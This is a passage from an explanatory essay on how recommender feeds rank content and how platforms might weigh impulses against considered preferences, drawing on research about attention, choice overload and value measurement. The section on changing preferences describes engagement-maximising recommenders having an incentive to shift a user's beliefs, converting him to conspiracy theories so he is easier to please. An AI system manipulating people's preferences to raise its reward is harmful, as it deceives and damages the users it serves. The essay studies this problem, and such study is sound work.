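The model also assumes that people like only items close to their own views, and that people with extreme views are more likely to like anything at all. Facebook data support both assumptions. When η is zero, most clicks go to items near the truth, because most items are near it. As η rises, the items that extreme users like move up the list, and everyone else clicks on them because they are at the top. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased engagement. It also increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6, and their measure of the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8.

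This result depends on limited attention, because the order of the list would not affect what people read if they clicked without regard to position. But limited attention only magnifies the preferences of the users who like items. When Germano and colleagues assume instead that moderate and extreme users are equally likely to like what they read, the result reverses, and a higher η moves items near the truth up the list. Misinformation and polarisation then both fall, while engagement still rises. They think this case fits sport and entertainment, where an earlier study of Facebook found no extra sharing at the extremes.

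Correcting for position would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would remove the head start a post gets from early luck, but extreme users would still give more than their share of the likes. To correct for that, a platform would have to count their likes differently or give all likes less weight. Germano and colleagues also let the platform build separate rankings for left-leaning and right-leaning users, in which the other side's clicks count for less. This increases polarisation and engagement but has little effect on misinformation, because each side mostly sees its own extreme items instead of the other's.

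Germano and colleagues cite as evidence Facebook's 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" update, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side after the update, compared with people who did not. The finding fits the model, but the two groups had chosen different news sources and could have diverged for other reasons. The update also changed how much the feed was personalised. The 2020 experiments with Meta found no such effect, which Germano and colleagues attribute partly to the experiments' short duration and partly to everyone else's feed staying the same.

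### How many options to show

Shorter lists might help people with limited attention. The best-known evidence is a supermarket experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), *When Choice Is Demotivating*, in which shoppers could taste either six jams or 24. Of those who stopped at the table, 30% bought a jam when there were six, and 3% when there were 24. Psychologists call it choice overload when extra options make people less likely to choose or less happy with their choice.

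Having more options does not reliably cause choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, looked for a pattern in those differences and found overload more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they want to choose with as little effort as possible. Someone comparing unfamiliar health insurance plans may therefore struggle with twelve, while a listener looking for a particular song can cope with a list of thousands.

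A better recommendation algorithm can make a long list harder to choose from, because it leaves fewer items that people can dismiss at a glance. In *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* (2010), Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues had people choose a film from their top five recommendations, from their top 20, or from a list of 20 in which only the first five were strong. People found the top 20 more attractive than the top five but harder to choose from. These effects roughly cancelled out, and people were about equally satisfied with their choices from all three lists.

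Kleinberg and colleagues give a different reason for short lists, which does not depend on anyone feeling overwhelmed. They extend their model of an impulsive and a deliberate self to sites that offer several videos to choose from after each one. The person first scans the thumbnails. If any of them appeals to her impulsive self, she clicks it at once. Otherwise her deliberate self picks the best option or leaves. If each of d options has a probability p of setting off an impulsive click, the probability that at least one does is

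1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

More options therefore give the deliberate self a better selection and a smaller chance of using it.

Suppose, for example, that p is 0.1, half of all videos are worth 4 to her and half are worth 1, and the time each one takes is worth 1. As before, there is a 20% chance after each video that she has had enough. The table follows from the model's rules.

| Options shown | Chance of an impulsive click | Videos per session | Net benefit |
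|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 34% | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 21 | 89% | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| 22 | 90% | 0 | 0 |

Four options are best for her. With four, there is already a 94% chance that at least one is worth 4, so more options can hardly improve the best one, but each still adds to the risk of an impulsive click. A company that chose the number by testing for longer sessions would settle on 21, where she gets almost nothing from her visits and would stop coming if there were one more option.

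Showing fewer options can sometimes increase engagement. More options can also make the user's deliberate self choosier. She fears getting drawn in and expects to see many videos, so she leaves unless one of them is really good. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which a longer list makes her better off but shortens her visits, so a company that maximised engagement would show too few options. They have no data on real thumbnails, and they assume that each set of options is independent of the last click. They mention the idea that too much choice overwhelms people only as an intuition and leave it out of the model. Overload on a particular site would be another reason to show fewer options.

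### When a summary replaces the list

Search engines increasingly put an AI-written summary above the results, and assistants often give an answer with no list of links. This saves readers from comparing ten links, but it also concentrates their attention more than any ranking does. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

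Pew did not assign summaries at random, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. They appeared far more often for long queries and full questions, which may need only a short answer. Google also objected that the study's searches were unrepresentative. But the 1% figure does not depend on the comparison, and it suggests that readers seldom opened the sources a summary cited. This does not show that readers were misled, since a correct summary may leave nothing to look up. When a summary contains an error, though, readers usually won't see the source page that could correct it.

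In the click model's terms, the summary is a first result that nearly everyone examines, while hardly anyone examines its sources. A source that the summary leaves out is even less likely to be examined. On an ordinary results page, the plumber in fifth place can still reach people who scroll down. If a summary names two plumbers, the choice of those two matters more than how the links below are ordered.

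The summary also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Pew found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. Some will have found their answer and others will have given up, but the record doesn't distinguish between them. Randomly swapping the order of the citations could still show how much a source gains from coming first, but with so few clicks, collecting enough data would take much longer. An assistant that gives a single reply has no second position to swap with. Its developer can give different replies to different people and compare their reactions, but each person will have seen only one reply.

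## Whether considered preferences should count for more than impulses

Suppose that a company could measure perfectly both what a person does on impulse and what she would choose on reflection. It would still have to decide which of them its ranking algorithm should serve. The two-selves model simply assumes that the deliberate self should win. The usual argument for siding with the deliberate self goes like this:

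1. People regret many of their impulsive choices.
2. They restrain themselves in advance, sometimes at a cost.
3. They identify with their reflective aims, not with the impulses that defeat them.
4. So an algorithm that serves people should serve those aims.

The third premise draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. As *Recommended Selves* explains, Frankfurt's standard case of inner conflict is an addict who fights his addiction and loses. Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". On this view, a feed that keeps someone watching until two in the morning serves a desire she would rather not have.

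### Testing the premises

Regret suggests that something went wrong, but it may also reflect the person's mood when she feels it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. Even choices made a week ahead, at a distance from temptation, varied with the time of day at which people made them. Someone at her desk who regrets watching videos last night may be giving too much weight to work, just as she gave it too little the night before. People can also regret having worked every evening and wish they had watched more television.

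People who set limits on their own phones seem to favour their considered preferences over their impulses, but Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why this doesn't settle which should count for more. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to watch a documentary in the evening, but when evening comes she prefers gossip. We could ask her which choice should prevail, but to bind her evening she would have to decide beforehand, at a distance from the temptation, just as she did at breakfast. Some people think that distance gives her a clearer view, while others think she can appreciate a pleasure properly only in the moment and over-intellectualises it beforehand. We can't tell from her choices alone who is right. Still, someone who keeps renewing a limit after weeks of living with it has experienced evenings both with and without it, so her decision deserves more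 weight than a first resolution.

People identify with some of their aims, but they don't have a settled aim about everything. Many people, for example, have no second-order desire about cat videos. *Recommended Selves* describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. If she begins to want this only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, the question helped to form the desire. A platform that surveys its users may also be shaping the preferences it tries to measure.

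The argument is therefore strongest where the three kinds of evidence agree, as when someone sets a limit, breaks it, regrets doing so and sets it again. It is weaker for the many choices that people neither regret nor think about.

### Three hard cases

After a ten-hour warehouse shift, a man wants to watch a quiz show. He would rate a documentary higher, but if someone asked him on Sunday what he would like to watch after work, he might well say a quiz show. His impulse and his considered preference would then agree, and a designer whose algorithm offered him documentaries would be confusing considered preferences with highbrow ones. To avoid this, the designer has to ask what the man wants to watch when he is tired, not what he values in general.

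The case is harder if he says on Sunday that he wants to spend his evenings learning Spanish. On Sunday he is rested and may forget how tired he will be, much as workers who have just had lunch may underestimate how hungry they will be later. On Tuesday evening he knows how tired he is but is less likely to think about what a year of such evenings adds up to. Since each judgement leaves something out, a sensible algorithm might offer him a short lesson first and the quiz show next, without treating the quiz show as a failure.

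The second case, described in *Recommended Selves*, is that of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". She would probably not have asked for any of this, so a system that relied only on stated preferences might never have shown it to her.

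House's experience supports using behaviour as evidence, but not simply following it. The recommendations led her to a question, which she answered by thinking about herself. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who consult algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. *Recommended Selves* replies that this applies only to people who accept the algorithm's answer without reflection.

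A person's reflection can also rest on misleading evidence. In an example from the same paper, Farah, a progressive Muslim, finds her feed filling with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and spends less time with her conservative relatives. But the algorithm may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. Explaining why she saw them would have helped her, but "people like you enjoyed this" would not, because it doesn't specify how those people are like her. Platforms also have reason to be careful with such inferences because a recommendation on a shared screen can reveal something the user has not yet decided to tell their family.

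The third case is a partisan who thinks it over and still wants to see only his own side. Such partisans may be common, since a simulated Twitter feed based on users' stated preferences contained less anger than the real one but was more one-sided. If an algorithm should serve considered preferences, it should show these partisans only their own side.

If a partisan says after reflection that he doesn't want to see opposing views, a designer shouldn't conclude that he hasn't really reflected just because she disagrees. She could more fairly ask whether he would change his mind after reading a good sample of the other side's posts. Some partisans would, and others would find their opinion confirmed. For the second group, the best reason to show opposing views is that their votes affect other people. That may be a good reason, but it isn't based on what they want, and a company that acts on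 it should say so.

### Whether there is an inner self to serve

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover what a person "really" wants by working out what they would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and object to the whole idea. They argue that it presupposes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have given no account of how such an agent would form its preferences.

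In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. Both groups would end up with either the mug or money. The gap seems irrational, but that doesn't establish either figure as the mug's true value to the students.

For their main argument, they imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts do not settle which matters more, SuperReasoner can take whichever is more prominent without making an error. Removing Joe's mistakes would then reveal no hidden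 preference between cake and fruit. A feed also displays some items more prominently than others, so many of its users' choices may be like Joe's.

The objection is weaker when people have a settled aim. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, and that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Some late-night viewers are like the drug user and others are like Joe, and an algorithm could defer to considered preferences only for the first group.

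*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence by distinguishing procedural rationality (reasoning well) from structural rationality (having attitudes that fit together). On the structural account, purifying someone's preferences does not require an agent inside her who reasons perfectly. But a person who eats cake and disapproves of eating it could become consistent by giving up either the cake or the disapproval, and consistency is no reason to choose one over the other.

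Considered preferences can also reflect social pressure. A teenager whose friends admire thinness may say, after careful thought, that she wants diet videos. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) point out that people's preferences depend on the values and norms around them and adapt to what is available. They do not regard all such influence as distortion. A parent's concern for a child's well-being depends on another person, yet it is part of who the parent is. Impulses are no freer of social influence, since people also click on what their friends admire.

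One partial remedy is to ask what someone would want if she knew more. The teenager might lose interest in the videos after learning what crash diets do to people. The question will not help if she already knows the facts and has absorbed her friends' values.

A designer can also mistake her own opinion for the user's. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The proposal is to estimate how the patient weighs probabilities and losses, replace those weights with the ones the theory requires, and act on the corrected preferences. But the patient may have meant every answer. Similarly, a designer who thinks gossip is worthless will find it easy to believe that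 users would agree with her on reflection.

### Respecting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel try to judge welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting selves should count. They separate the options a person chooses between from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time of day or the order of a list. Option x is better for her than option y (written x P* y) if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If a woman chooses one programme for tonight over another in the morning but reverses her choice in the evening, neither programme is better for her by this definition.

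| When she chooses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Documentary | Comedy | Gossip |
| Evening | Comedy | Gossip | Documentary |

She never chooses gossip when she could have comedy, so a feed that replaces gossip with comedy makes her better off. The rule doesn't rank the documentary against comedy, because her morning and evening choices between the two conflict.

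Bernheim and Rangel prove that a series of improvements under P* can't bring her back to where she started. They also prove that if she picks something in circumstances that count, no other available option is better for her under P*. But the more her choices vary with her mood and the layout of the screen, the fewer pairs of options P* can rank, which makes it less useful to a platform.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. In a feed, a click on a misleading headline is suspect for the same reason, because the reader expected a different article. This objection doesn't apply to a click on gossip if the reader knew what she would get. Bernheim and Rangel mention that an impairment that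 stops people from carrying out their intentions could also be relevant. But whether ordinary weak self-control is such an impairment is very close to the question their method was supposed to avoid.

Their method can also favour a person's earlier self over her later ones. They consider someone who gives extra weight to the present whenever she divides her spending over time. If they count only decisions in which she commits to a whole plan at once, not those made in stages, the best plan is the one she would choose at the start. Her later choices can't overrule it because nobody can choose past consumption, so those choices don't show what she would later have wanted for the earlier periods. If the same reasoning applied to a week of television, it would favour the plan she made on Monday, because her choices on Friday couldn't show what she would by then have wanted to watch on Monday.

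### When the system changes the person

So far, the person's considered preference has stayed the same while the algorithm tried to find it. But a feed can also change what she wants on reflection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. They use θ for everything about a person that affects her judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action *a* and the world moves from state *s* to state *s′*, she judges the result by a reward

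R_θ(s, a, s′)

The action can change θ as well as the state. The probability of each new combination is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy, or rule for choosing actions, gives the highest expected total reward according to every θ that the person could come to have. The possible versions of her then disagree about what the system should do.

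In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he dislikes them and scores each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a believer, and he then scores each showing at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to disliking them. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 with the original Bob, and the system can act three times.

| Whose judgement counts | Show conspiracy theories three times | Do nothing |
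|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he ends up | 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement come closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Such a system has an incentive to convert Bob to conspiracy theories, even though it isn't designed to promote them, because he would then be easier to please.

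Using Bob's original judgement protects him here, but it would harm him if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system first learned his preferences. If he later began to doubt them, the system would try to steer him back. Following someone's original wishes can also lead them into a life that doesn't suit them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but a system that serves his original ambition would keep encouraging him to continue.

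Most readers will side with the original Bob, but nothing in the mathematics justifies that choice. Suppose the system keeps offering a student chemistry videos, which bore her at first, until she comes to love the subject. Her numbers could be the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to persist. The two cases differ in whether the change was legitimate, which the formal model leaves out.

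An algorithm that always serves considered preferences would be an example of what Carroll and colleagues call "privileged reward", in which the designer treats one set of judgements as correct. They do not object if she chooses well, but she has to make that choice herself. In the partisan's case, she would need to know whether he would have wanted to see only his own side if the feed had not shown it to him for five years.

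Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the system did nothing. Under this rule, the system would leave Bob alone but would also withhold the chemistry videos. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do so, to help friends whose wishes change.

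### Judging a system by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an individual's preferences should not be the final standard for judging an AI system. They think learning and satisfying preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality. But when a system helps someone with many parts of her life over several years, her preferences will turn out to be incomplete or to conflict over time. They propose judging such a system by the norms of its role, such as what a good assistant should do.

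A librarian's practice shows how this might work. She will find a tired reader a light novel without lecturing him about literature. If a reader's borrowing suggests something about his sexuality, she may display a relevant book, but she won't tell him what she has inferred. She gives a partisan the book he asks for and does not hide the opposing one. She can do all this without knowing anyone's true self. People can also debate her duties in public, which is hard to do with an algorithm's estimate of a private preference.

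But people disagree about what a feed is for, whereas librarians have had generations to work out what they owe their readers. A good entertainer would give the partisan what he enjoys, while a good newspaper editor would sometimes print things the partisan dislikes, and a platform could choose whichever role suits its business. Role norms also leave room for preferences, since a good librarian considers what readers want. They can rule out converting Bob because he will be easier to please, but they don't determine how many quiz shows to offer after work.

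### Nudges, skills and a choice of ranker

A platform that favours considered preferences can be accused of paternalism. One response is to nudge people by changing how options appear without removing any. As Infante and colleagues recount, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, and customers will take more of whatever is there. A feed also has to put something first, and even chronological order favours people who post often. Sunstein and Thaler want the director to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by the customers' own judgment.

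If the arrangement determines what customers want, however, they may have no independent judgement for the director to follow, and she will probably rely on her own view that fruit is better than cake. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch worry instead that a nudge exploiting a flaw in someone's decision-making leaves her with less control over her own evaluations than an honest argument would, even if she benefits. A platform could partly address this worry by telling users what it has moved up the feed and letting them undo the change.

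Teaching people skills, or "boosting", aims to improve their decisions without steering them towards a particular one. The words "look right" painted on the road at a London crossing help visitors there, but learning to check both ways makes them safer at every crossing. An equivalent for feeds might be learning to recognise headlines that withhold the one fact the reader wants, or making a rule about where to keep the phone overnight. People can use such skills on any platform and decide what to use them for.

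But boosting requires more effort from the people whose limits caused the problem. Using a skill takes attention, and a tired person making automatic choices may forget she has it. Boosting therefore works better for occasional decisions that people have time to think about than for quick, repeated ones, such as whether to keep swiping at the end of an evening.

A third response is to let people choose who ranks their feeds. *Recommended Selves* describes Francis Fukuyama's proposal for "middleware", independent services that users could plug into their social media accounts. One person might pick a filter from a group of universities that vouches for sources, and another a filter from a church or a football club. The social media company would no longer have to decide what its users want on reflection, and people could leave a service that misjudged them.

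This fits the approach that Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, later developed. According to Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants economists to judge policies by "contractarianism" instead of utilitarianism. Broadly, a contractarian asks which arrangements each person could accept for their own reasons, rather than which outcome a planner thinks best for them.

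People still choose a ranker at a distance, so the choice favours their considered preferences for the reasons Bernheim and Rangel give. The man from the warehouse might sign up on Sunday for a service that offers only Spanish lessons and cancel it on Tuesday. The partisan could choose a service that shows him only his own side. House would probably not have chosen one that specialised in lesbian storylines, although a good service could leave room for surprises.

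Many people may never choose a service. *Recommended Selves* cites research finding that many users see no value in the controls platforms already offer, but adds that this may not be true of more ambitious controls such as middleware. People who don't choose will get the default, and whoever sets it is in the same position as the cafeteria director.

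## Ranking content by considered preferences

Whoever sets a feed's default has to estimate what its users would want on reflection. Survey answers, actions that take more thought than a click, return visits, and instructions in the user's own words can all help, though each tends to mislead in a different way.

### Using a few answers to interpret many clicks

A platform can ask people whether a post was worth their time, but the question interrupts them and few will answer. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 2018 report that tens of thousands of people opted in to Facebook's surveys each week, a tiny number for a site with more than two billion users. Answers this sparse are little help in judging a single post. If ten people rate it and seven approve, the true share could easily be anywhere between 40% and 90%. But the platform also knows how each respondent behaved, so it can pool the answers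 to learn what a given behaviour usually indicates about whether a post was worth someone's time.

Suppose that a news app asks 2,000 readers, just after they close an article, whether it was worth their time. Of those who left early, 20% say yes, and of those who read to the end, 70% do. The app can then apply these rates to every article, including those that no respondent read:

score = 0.2 × P(opens and leaves early) + 0.7 × P(reads to the end)

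The table compares two articles, each shown to 10,000 people. All the numbers are invented.

| | Teasing headline | Plain explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the article | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Leave early | 2,700 | 300 |
| Read to the end | 300 | 1,200 |
| Estimated to find it worthwhile | 750 | 900 |

Ranking by clicks would put the teasing headline first by two to one, but the calibrated score reverses the order. This score is a weighted sum of predicted actions, like X's, but its weights come from readers' answers instead of the company's judgement.

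The calibration assumes that reading to the end means much the same for every article. The 70% could be an average of 90% for recipes and 50% for gossip, in which case the app would overrate gossip. Estimating the two rates separately would require more answers. The calibration would also be wrong if satisfied readers were more willing to answer, and more so for some kinds of article than for others.

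So far the score counts only satisfied people, so an item that tempts enough people can score well even if it disappoints most of them. A designer can correct this by subtracting something for each disappointed person, to reflect the value of what they could have done with the time. In the next example, each disappointed person counts as −0.5.

| Out of 100 people shown the item | Open it | Find it worthwhile | Disappointed | Score |
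|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on Roman history | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Comedy sketch | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Video with a misleading title | 40 | 8 | 32 | −8 |

Ranking by stated value would fill the feed with admirable items that few people open if the algorithm considered only the share of viewers who approved of each item. The lecture would come first for everyone, and 99 people in 100 would scroll past it, like the would-be gambler in Anwar and colleagues' model who ignores the informational video. If the algorithm also considers how many people open each item, the sketch comes first and the lecture still ranks above the misleading video. But the lecture's high approval comes from the one person in 100 who chose it. The others might like it less, and a survey of viewers can't show this.

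### Answers that flatter the person giving them

People may say an article on trade policy was worth their time because they feel it should have been. The ranking would stay the same if they exaggerated equally about everything, but they probably exaggerate more about serious subjects. An algorithm that ranked articles by their unadjusted answers would therefore show too many on trade policy.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured young Americans' preferences in two less direct ways. Participants first had one minute, with a timer on the screen, to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, based on how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Half the posts in each set came from low-quality sources,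 such as conspiracy sites and hyper-partisan pages.

The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts, but they did not react to them significantly more often. Kim and colleagues had selected only participants who reacted to a kind of low-quality post to which they gave at most one coin. Only four of the 38 people they checked failed to meet this condition, but it was easy to meet, so the study provides little evidence of how large or common such gaps are on real platforms. The timer may also explain part of the difference, because participants had to react quickly but had no such deadline when giving coins.

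The coins prevent people from approving of everything, but someone who wants to look serious can still give all ten to science and fact-checking. In follow-up interviews, Kim and colleagues therefore asked participants to design a feed for somebody else, which spared them from defending their own habits. Each participant picked one of three invented people, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and ranked posts for that person from a set of 15.

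The feeds participants built had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. They resembled the engagement feed even less than random selections did. They leaned left and the engagement feed leaned right, but both mixed sources from the two sides to a similar degree. In contrast, the simulated Twitter feed based on users' stated preferences was more one-sided than Twitter's own. One reason for the difference may be that the Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while these participants decided what another person ought to see. People may be more high-minded when choosing for someone else, so the persona reduces one distortion but may introduce another. The set of posts was also small and balanced by design.

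Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy and educational news but did not know which sources were reliable. A ranking algorithm could help people like them by combining their goals with outside information about which sources are reliable.

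### What satisfaction with long sessions reveals

A platform can also ask people how satisfied they were with a whole session. The simplest test is whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. If such changes lower satisfaction, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest relying less on engagement. Their two-selves model also supports a finer test, comparing long and short sessions on the same feed.

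The platform can't see where the items a person wanted end and the overrun begins. But if the moreishness p and the span q are different, the average number of items she wanted in a session of t items is

N(t) = 1/(1 − β) − tβᵗ/(1 − βᵗ), where β = q/p

Her average net benefit from a session of that length is v × N(t) − W × t, where v is the value of an item she wants and W is what the time would be worth elsewhere. The table shows this benefit for the earlier feed of gossip clips, with p = 0.9, q = 0.8, v = 3 and W = 1.

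| Items in the session | Items she wanted, on average | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 8.1 | −5.7 |

Satisfaction rises until the ninth item and then falls. A session of five items is better than a session of one because the user probably wanted more of the items in it. But because p is greater than q, overruns tend to last longer than her interest does, and a very long session is mostly overrun. However long the session lasts, she wanted fewer than nine of its items on average.

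Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in the longest sessions, satisfaction always falls if p is greater than q and always rises if q is greater than p. They also show that satisfaction can rise and then fall only if v is more than twice W. A platform that finds this rise and fall in its surveys can conclude that its content is valuable but very hard to stop consuming, and that its users might welcome help in stopping.

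A feed may be doing harm even if satisfaction keeps rising as sessions get longer. When moreishness and span are both 0.8, each additional item is associated with an average gain of half a unit, but the user loses 4 of the 10 units she would otherwise get from a visit because she stays too long. Checking whether satisfaction rises with session length detects moreishness only when it is greater than the span.

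The platform should also compare sessions by the same person. People with free evenings may watch for longer and give up less by doing so. If the platform pools them with busier people, satisfaction could seem to rise with session length even though both groups are watching more than they want to.

It is more direct to ask people how many items they had wanted to watch. If they watch 14 on average and say they wanted five, the average overrun is nine. In the model the overrun is p/(1 − p), so p is 9/10. But people may not remember what they intended, and someone embarrassed about watching 14 videos may claim that she wanted two.

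### Actions that take more thought

A designer can also give more weight to deliberate actions, such as reading an article to the end, without surveying users. This leaves less data to work with, because people finish fewer articles than they open and comment on fewer still. The typical error is to mistake effort for approval, since someone may write a long reply out of anger. Finishing can also mean very little for a ten-second clip, which may end before the viewer has decided whether to keep watching.

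Designers therefore need to know how much each action reveals about what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden variable that is either present or absent, and estimate the probability that it is present given everything the user did. They connect this variable to the data through an "anchor", an action whose meaning they assume they know. For Twitter notifications, they chose pressing "See less often" as the anchor and assumed that users never press it on notifications they value.

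If that is right, every press comes from a notification that the user did not value. For any group of notifications, it follows that

share not valued = (rate of presses in the group) ÷ (rate of presses among those in the group that users did not value)

Suppose users do not value 500 of 1,000 notifications, and press the button on 40 of those 500, or 8%. They click on 300 of the 1,000 and press the button on 15 of those, or 5%. People often click on a notification to find out whether they want it, which makes them more likely to press the button afterwards. If they press it on 15% of the unwanted notifications they click, they did not value a third of what they clicked (5 divided by 15). Dividing by the 8% for all unwanted notifications would instead give 62.5%, wrongly making a click look like a bad sign.

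Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with real data from three days of notifications that Twitter's algorithms had selected. Without the link between clicking and pressing the button, their model estimated a 0.32 probability that a user valued a notification she had clicked, which was below the 0.5 they had assumed for notifications in general. Including the link raised the estimate to 0.65. The table gives some results from the fuller model.

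| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

The model can also account for combinations of actions. If a user opened Twitter from a notification on her phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimate was 0.91. If she was already in the app when she clicked, a long stay was weak evidence about the notification, and the estimate was 0.64. A weighted sum gives time in the app the same weight in both cases.

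The calculation depends on knowing how people behave towards notifications they don't value, which nobody observes. Milli and colleagues estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of those the algorithm chose. They acknowledge that the approach is rough, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them whether or not people value the results. Some of what the method counts as value may therefore only be clickability.

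The anchor also misses some kinds of dissatisfaction. Someone who can't stop watching, or who enjoys arguing with people she despises, may never press "See less often", and the method will count her behaviour as a sign of value. This may partly explain the high figure for replies. A positive anchor would have problems too. Milli and colleagues note that people also mark tweets as favourites to save them for later or to end a conversation. They suggest comparing their estimates with survey answers but report no such comparison, and they did not test whether ranking by the estimates made users better off.

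Whatever method a platform uses, it has to repeat the process as its product changes. Milli and colleagues give the example of video on Twitter. Once videos began to play automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that the user valued it.

### Return visits

People decide to come back to a platform the next day while they are away from the feed, so coming back may reflect their considered preferences better than staying does. Agarwal and colleagues' model, described earlier, separates returns driven by impulse from returns driven by usefulness by assuming that the effect of an impulse fades faster than the effect of a useful visit. Ranking content also requires estimating which of these effects each item has on each person.

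It does this by describing each item as a vector, a list of numbers that it can learn from ordinary engagement data. Each person has two vectors, one for what draws her in and one for what she finds useful, and the system learns these only from the timing of her visits. To calculate how much an item draws her in or how useful she finds it, the system multiplies the item's numbers by the corresponding numbers in the relevant vector and adds up the results.

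Suppose two numbers describe each item, one for gossip and one for tutorials. A woman's impulsive vector is (0.8, 0.1) and her usefulness vector is (0.1, 0.7). The system represents a session by the average of its items, so an evening with three gossip clips and one tutorial is (0.75, 0.25). That session scores about 0.63 for impulse and 0.25 for usefulness. A session with one gossip clip and three tutorials scores about 0.28 for impulse and 0.55 for usefulness. The system can then favour items that score well on usefulness, even if she spends longer on the others.

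This method doesn't require asking users questions, but it takes time and a lot of data. A click provides evidence about one item within seconds, while a return visit may come days later and reflects everything in the previous sessions. If tutorials make up a quarter of every session, the system can't tell how they affect return visits, because their share never varies.

Useful content doesn't always bring people back. A clear video on fixing a dripping tap may end the viewer's need for such videos, while a poor one sends her back for another. An algorithm that measures usefulness by return visits would then rank the poor video higher. The error would be worst on services that people hope to stop using, such as job sites and dating apps.

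### Instructions in plain language

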